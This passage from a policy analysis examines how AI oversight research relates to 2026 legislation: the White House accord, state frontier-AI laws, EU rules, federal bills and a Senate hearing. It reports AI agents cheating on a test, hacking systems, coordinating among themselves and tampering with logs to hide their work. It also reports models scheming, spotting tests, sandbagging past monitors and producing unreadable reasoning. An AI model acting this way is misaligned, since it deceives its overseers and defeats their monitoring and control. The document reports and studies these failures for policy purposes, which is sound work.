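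Extending these experiments to oversight research is a considerable step. The voluntary programmes changed, or at least promised to change, what companies did, whereas a paper on debate reports that a method worked in an experiment and doesn't commit its publisher to anything. Officials may therefore find the paper less reassuring, or they may not notice the difference. Unlike most companies announcing recycling schemes, AI companies also tell officials that their products could cause a catastrophe, which makes the problem seem larger as well as more manageable.

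An experiment on AI would therefore have to separate the effect of research from the effect of promises. Besides comparing briefings with and without an oversight result, it could have two more groups of officials read about a voluntary commitment, made by one company in one version and by the whole industry in the other. If support for a law fell only in these two groups, the critics' objection would apply to voluntary commitments and not to research.

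Such a study would need to be fairly large. Suppose that 60% of people who read a briefing with neither addition support a law. By a common rule of thumb, reliably detecting a drop of 5 percentage points takes about 1,500 people in each group, because 16 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² is 1,536. Recruiting that many voters is feasible, but recruiting that many officials is difficult. Detecting a drop of 15 points takes only about 170 people per group. An experiment on officials might miss a modest effect, so a result of "no difference" from a small sample would not show that the companies' voluntary action has no effect on support for the law.

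### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after four weeks of public alarm about AI, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia.

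The accord asks companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
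3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. According to the agreement, turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense, and the signatories are committed to them regardless.

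Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to the president's leadership, which Basu interprets as a declaration that the job was done.

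Trump may not have considered the matter completely settled. He said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools but did not suggest who might sit on it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026).

### Whether the accord rests on oversight methods

The first layer depends on methods for supervising AI, and the obvious candidate is the AI monitoring that OpenAI and Anthropic already use. As Mascellino describes it, though, the accord sets an aim and lets the companies choose the method. It doesn't call for debate, AI feedback or weak-to-strong training, and it sets no minimum rate for catching misbehaviour through monitoring.

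The other three layers resemble a large company's financial controls, with internal auditors, outside auditors and a board committee. That arrangement works fairly well for accounts because accountants largely agree on what correct accounts look like. AI auditors have no such agreement. They can confirm that a monitor is running and that staff follow up on its warnings without knowing how much it misses. For example, OpenAI's monitors were running when they missed most of GPT-6 Astra's covertly poor work.

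Outside evaluation is still better than a promise alone, if companies give evaluators enough access. METR and Redwood Research had already found serious gaps at OpenAI in an exercise like the one the third layer describes. It is less clear what the public would learn from such audits. According to Mascellino, the auditors' reports go to a board committee. If the reports go no further, citizens will know no more about the companies' safeguards than before, and the assumption behind Maxwell and colleagues' reassuring result will still fail.

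BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) had made a similar distinction in June, in commenting on Trump's executive order on voluntary testing. It argues that accountability usually requires standards, transparency, independent evaluation and a way to compare a company's conduct with its promises. BBB National Programs works in industry self-regulation and has an interest in recommending more of it, which makes its doubts about purely voluntary review more telling. By this test, the accord offers independent evaluation, lets the companies write the standards, and is weakest on transparency.

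The accord's language on hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached or broken into systems outside their tests. These failures created the pressure, and the companies responded by promising to manage the risk. The signatories didn't need research successes to produce the accord, whereas in the critics' account such successes are what reassure officials. If the accord weakened support for law, it did so because a voluntary commitment crowded out legislation, and oversight research played at most a supporting part by making the promised monitoring believable.

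### Whether the accord slowed legislation

The accord had the features that Malhotra and colleagues found most effective. Most of the leading American developers signed at once, and the president announced it beside them at the White House. The timing also fits Maxwell and colleagues' model, since an industry has more reason than usual to do something visible when the public is worried. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, reported by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. Congressional elections were five weeks away.

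However, federal legislation was making little progress before the accord. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), published two weeks earlier, described Trump as leading the opposition to recent calls by Amodei, Sam Altman, Musk and others for more government oversight. Trump had just dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House.

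Congress can fail to act on AI without being reassured by companies' safety work, and its members gave other reasons for their inaction. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Senator Rick Scott, a Republican, pointed out that Congress had not even passed a budget. ABC News also reported that a bipartisan Senate group had recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and its safeguards in 2024, with little follow-up.

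Trump and Sacks are therefore poor examples of crowding out, although their words fit it well. Both opposed new rules before and after the accord. The accord gave them something to cite, which may have made their position easier to defend, but it didn't change their minds. Maxwell and colleagues' model doesn't cover this situation either, because in it governments respond to pressure from companies and citizens, whereas here the president helped create the voluntary programme and then praised it as a form of protection.

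Less than two weeks later, investors and company founders at a San Francisco technology festival were delighted with the White House's stance on regulation, according to *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026), an Associated Press report published by KQED. The report described the country as further from governing AI than it had been a few years before. That is a fair description of the federal government, where Trump had rescinded the previous administration's executive order on AI, but less so of the states, several of which had passed laws on frontier models. The founders were also celebrating a president's policy, and would have had much the same reason to celebrate if he had announced it without an accord.

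Not all the companies treated the accord as a substitute for law. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, companies always lobby for weaker rules, so companies offer voluntary programmes and their opponents campaign for laws. But Amodei signed the accord in September and proposed binding legislation in November. Congress also remained active after the accord, and by early December its members had put forward three major bills on frontier AI.

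The accord may still have had an effect despite those bills. Without it, Congress might have acted sooner, or a few hesitant Republicans might have sponsored them. The best place to look for crowding out would be among legislators who were undecided in September, especially any who favoured mandatory audits before the accord and afterwards said the companies were already arranging their own. A single well-documented case of that kind would be better evidence on the third premise than the president's praise.

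The accord could also strengthen the case for legislation. BBB National Programs points out that voluntary standards often become reference points for regulators and courts deciding what counts as reasonable conduct. Six companies have now committed to outside audits and board oversight, and have signed a statement that these measures might one day belong in law. A signatory that later calls mandatory audits unworkable will have to explain why it promised to do them voluntarily.

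## What lawmakers have taken from oversight research

Three American states had passed laws on the most capable AI models before the companies signed the White House accord. If the feasibility argument is right, those laws and the federal bills that followed should contain safeguards that somebody had already tried. They do, but lawmakers took most of these safeguards from companies' risk management practices, such as written safety policies and outside testing, and very little from experiments on debate, AI critique or weak-to-strong generalization.

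### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, replaced the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It follows the recommendations of a group of experts Newsom convened after the veto, and an analysis for the California Assembly calls it a "very light-touch approach". A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write, implement and publish a safety framework for its most capable models, according to the bill's official summary, which CalMatters reproduces. Developers must also publish transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents, and employees who report violations get stronger protection, according to a California Legislature analysis.

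California's SB 53 requires a company's framework to explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous and what it does then. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards, but once it has published the framework, failing to follow it breaks the law and can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Two clauses concern oversight directly. One requires a framework to cover the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its oversight mechanisms. The other requires companies to report when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, unless this happens in a test meant to provoke such behaviour. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that New York's law also treats this kind of deception as a reportable incident, whereas an early federal draft did not.

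Both clauses assume that companies supervise their models, but California sets no minimum standard for that supervision. A company whose monitors miss most deception will have less to report than one with good monitors, so a low number of reports could mean either that the models are safe or that their deception is going undetected.

The threshold for reporting is also high. Deception counts only if it shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased, and loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. California officials say even the Hugging Face hack fell below the threshold.

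New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers above the same revenue threshold. They must publish frameworks and must report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect on the same day and adds an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require one.

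None of these three laws requires a particular oversight method, but all three require companies to publish a framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced this to the fight over SB 1047, after which the main state bills put more emphasis on transparency and less on liability. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to signs of a wider consensus on requiring companies to implement and publish such documents. Christiano's prediction has held up fairly well here, because companies were writing frameworks before any legislature required them.

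### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it shows developers how to meet binding duties in the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign the code must find another way to comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models and is much more detailed than the American state laws.

Signatories must write a safety framework and send it to the European Commission's AI Office. They must assess four risks in particular, including losing control of a model, and in most cases they must bring in independent evaluators. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

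Of the four texts, the chapter comes closest to naming an oversight method. It suggests safeguards but leaves the choice to the company. Its examples include filtering a model's inputs and outputs and releasing the model in stages. Among newer options, it mentions making a model's chain of thought transparent and defending against a model that undermines other safeguards.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is already in routine use, and debate is not known to be. It therefore makes sense that the drafters listed only monitoring, which fits the feasibility argument. But OpenAI's chief scientist reported in September 2026 that the company could rely on this monitoring less and less. A law that had required it in 2025 might already need replacing, and developers warn of this problem when they object to rules that name techniques.

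### Three federal proposals

As of 4 December 2026, there were three serious proposals in Congress for regulating the most capable models, and none had become law. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its new members take office in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain. None would override stronger state laws. They differ most over who does the testing and what a company must do before release:

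| Proposal | Who tests models | What release depends on |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised bill (Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act, bill (Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies | Meeting government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block release |

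Only the SAFE draft would put government evaluators inside companies, where they would test models before internal use as well as before release. MONITOR is the only draft that would set up a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, and only SAFE has a Republican backer. Its emergency powers to halt a model would start almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call a very long wait at the present pace of AI.

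The SAFE draft also contains the clause most relevant to scalable oversight, which would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

Specifying a level is difficult. Suppose that a company's AI agents propose 20,000 code changes a day and a careful engineer can review 40. Reviewing them all would take 500 engineers. If AI reviewers read every change and people checked 1% of them, five engineers would be enough, but the rule would be only as good as the AI reviewers. CAISI would need to know how often those reviewers miss a serious fault, probably from tests with planted faults. The draft so far contains only the phrase, but oversight research could supply the number that a regulation needs.

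FRONTIER has changed a good deal since three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The original version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to FAI, a think tank. Trahan's revision drops that provision, and Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined it.

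### The hearing of 30 September

The day after the accord, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. The hearing shows unusually clearly how research reaches legislators. Hawley said Sam Altman had declined an invitation. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the invitation had arrived the previous Friday and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). None of the five witnesses worked for an AI developer.

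Chris Painter, METR's president, gave the senators figures on the Hugging Face hack. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the hack. They found ways to cheat on the test and then tried to disguise how they had completed their tasks, sometimes by interfering with logs. According to *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter aimed to give policymakers reliable information about what people had actually observed.

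Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming, where a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing its own goals. He told the subcommittee that researchers already see scheming and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. To support the claim that abilities are outpacing alignment, Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, cited a test of how much Claude could speed up the code for training a small model. Claude made the code three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026.

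Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had found reasoning that was partly not in English and that people could not fully understand. Training other models to interpret such reasoning would be a form of scalable oversight. Hobbhahn told the senators that this could be done but seemed "a very brittle solution".

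Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who criticised the company over SB 1047, now leads a small research group, the AI Futures Project. He said that the agents in the hack had apparently gone through some alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He expects it to become harder to notice such problems, for three reasons:

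- Models know when people are evaluating them, so their behaviour in tests will soon say almost nothing about how they behave elsewhere.
- Their written reasoning is becoming less useful to monitors.
- They are getting so good at hacking that they might cover up evidence of what they have done.

He also quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who already faces the problem scalable oversight is supposed to solve. Selsam wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and struggles to engage properly with the models' explanations of it.

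In the published accounts of the hearing, almost everything the two men cited showed oversight failing or weakening. Chain-of-thought monitoring was a partial exception. Kokotajlo said that reading models' reasoning had given people a decent understanding of them for several years, but that this "golden era" seemed to be ending.

### What the witnesses asked for

Hobbhahn asked for a law requiring "embedded evaluations", in which qualified outsiders with the same access as employees test a model throughout its development. According to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Hobbhahn also wanted preventive monitoring and controls, AI reasoning that people can read, and a more predictable science of AI training.

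A duty to keep reasoning readable would need careful drafting. Google's training accident suggested that a model can learn to mention fewer shortcuts without taking fewer. A company that trained its models to produce clear reasoning for the regulator might get reasoning that was clear but incomplete. A safer law would restrict the pressure that companies put on the reasoning during training, though inspectors would then need access to the training.

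Kokotajlo had two main requests. He wanted far more transparency, because OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents, and only briefly. According to LaCasse, this included disclosing incident logs and how much computing power companies use for alignment and control. He also wanted the government to move computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower share.

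He also offered a way to tell real restraint from safety-washing. If companies were really slowing down, their progress towards automated AI research would slow visibly. This test is attractive because no one has to judge a company's motives or its oversight papers. But outsiders would need to see the progress data, so the test depends on the transparency he asked for first.

The senators responded in different ways. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said the country could not rely on voluntary commitments. Joni Ernst and Rick Scott, both Republicans, worried about falling behind China. Ashley Moody, another Republican, asked about incident reporting. Hawley repeatedly raised liability and said developers should pay for the damage their products cause.

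### Did research or the hack change minds?

Hawley announced his liability bill the day before the hearing, so the testimony can't have prompted it. The bill also doesn't depend much on the science of oversight, since a court can make a company pay for a hack without knowing which monitor would have stopped it.

Citations in official records are weak evidence for the same reason. In a 2025 House hearing, Representative Scott Perry submitted an Apollo Research paper on scheming for the record. The paper reported that several models would deceive their developers in tests when the models' goals conflicted with the developers'. The record doesn't show that the paper changed anyone's view.

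The security incidents of 2026 are the most obvious rival explanation. On 23 July, while the White House was monitoring OpenAI's disclosure of the hack, House members proposed an AI Kill Switch Act and a separate bill for independent audits (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). The first would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation (Washington Examiner, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). By August members of Congress were demanding urgent action (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #79*, 2026). A coalition of campaign groups also cited the summer's incidents, along with accounts from whistleblowers, when it wrote to Senate leaders in September (ARI, 2026).

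*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change in policy debate to April, before the hack, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and what it could do in cyberattacks. Officials in the Trump administration had until then dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months. On this account, they reacted to a demonstration of what AI could do rather than of how people might supervise it.

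FRONTIER grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that predates the hack, so the hack can't be why its sponsors started work. The hack may still have made other members more willing to support the bill.

The clause on deceptive models in SB 53 is more likely to reflect the influence of research. Newsom signed the law in September 2025, ten months before the Hugging Face hack, when much of the public evidence that models might deceive their developers came from experiments. The clause excludes evaluations meant to elicit deception, an exception that probably wouldn't occur to someone who didn't know such evaluations existed. Encode and the Secure AI Project, two groups that follow this research, were among the bill's sponsors. This evidence is circumstantial, but the incidents of 2026 cannot explain the clause.

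The SAFE draft's sources are harder to identify. Hobbhahn asked for evaluators inside companies, and two months later the draft would put them there, but working for the government. Kokotajlo asked for limits on the resources going into automated AI research, and the draft would allow limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". But Dario Amodei had called for slower AI development earlier in September, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as the first step in the companies' own plan. The drafters could have drawn on Hobbhahn, Amodei or another source.

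The influence of research on lawmakers is also hard to separate from the influence of incidents, because researchers explain the incidents. After OpenAI's agents carried out the hack, METR's investigation helped establish how they had cooperated. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) then used the case to argue for embedded evaluators. It argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problem, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Lawmakers may have wanted to act because of the hack but learned from researchers what to put in the bill.

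This would support the argument from failure more than the hope that successful demonstrations lead to legislation. To confirm it, someone would need the drafts, the sponsors' correspondence with witnesses, or a staff member willing to explain where a clause came from.

### Enforcing rules that companies wrote

The state laws have revived the argument over self-governance by making companies' own frameworks enforceable, which gives legal standing to documents written by the companies they are supposed to control. In their September letter, the campaign groups opposed this and asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. Hawley made the same point at the hearing when he complained that AI executives say they want regulation but also want to write it.

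The objection is also practical. If a company can break the law by breaking a promise, its lawyers have a reason to make the promise vague. An auditor could check the claim "We monitor all our internal agents", and a company that made it would be in trouble if its monitoring had gaps, as OpenAI's did when METR tested it. "We maintain appropriate monitoring" would be almost impossible to break. A company could also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate, voluntary document.

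Supporters of the laws can reply that enforceable promises are better than the ones companies made before. Nobody could make OpenAI show how much computing power it had given to its superintelligence team. Had the pledge been part of a framework under SB 53, California could have sued if the company broke it. But the pledge was vaguely worded, so a prosecutor would have had to prove what it meant.

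A company can also change its framework without getting permission, though SB 53 requires it to publish any material change within 30 days and give its reasons. It could therefore abandon a promise to pause development, as long as it did so openly and before it broke the promise. Publicity may discourage this, but Anthropic loosened its own policy in February 2026 and explained its reasons at length.

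The penalties are also small. California's maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company the law covers, which takes in about $1.4 million a day on annual revenue of $500 million. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover (about 11 days' revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that expected to gain weeks on a competitor might accept the Californian fine as a cost of business, unless the damage to its reputation was much worse.

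Companies may try to influence the statute too. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. Amodei's proposal the following month would let the government block risky training, so the leaked draft wasn't the company's final position. But the draft gives some support to Hawley's suspicion that companies would like to write the rules.

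The best reply to the objection is that a company-written framework needn't remain the standard. If auditors tested several companies' monitors with planted sabotage and published the results, a legislature would know what detection rate was achievable and could make it the minimum. Illinois's audits won't begin until 2028, but Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Legislators could use either set of audits to write a stricter rule, but only if the auditors measure how well oversight works and the results are shared outside the company.
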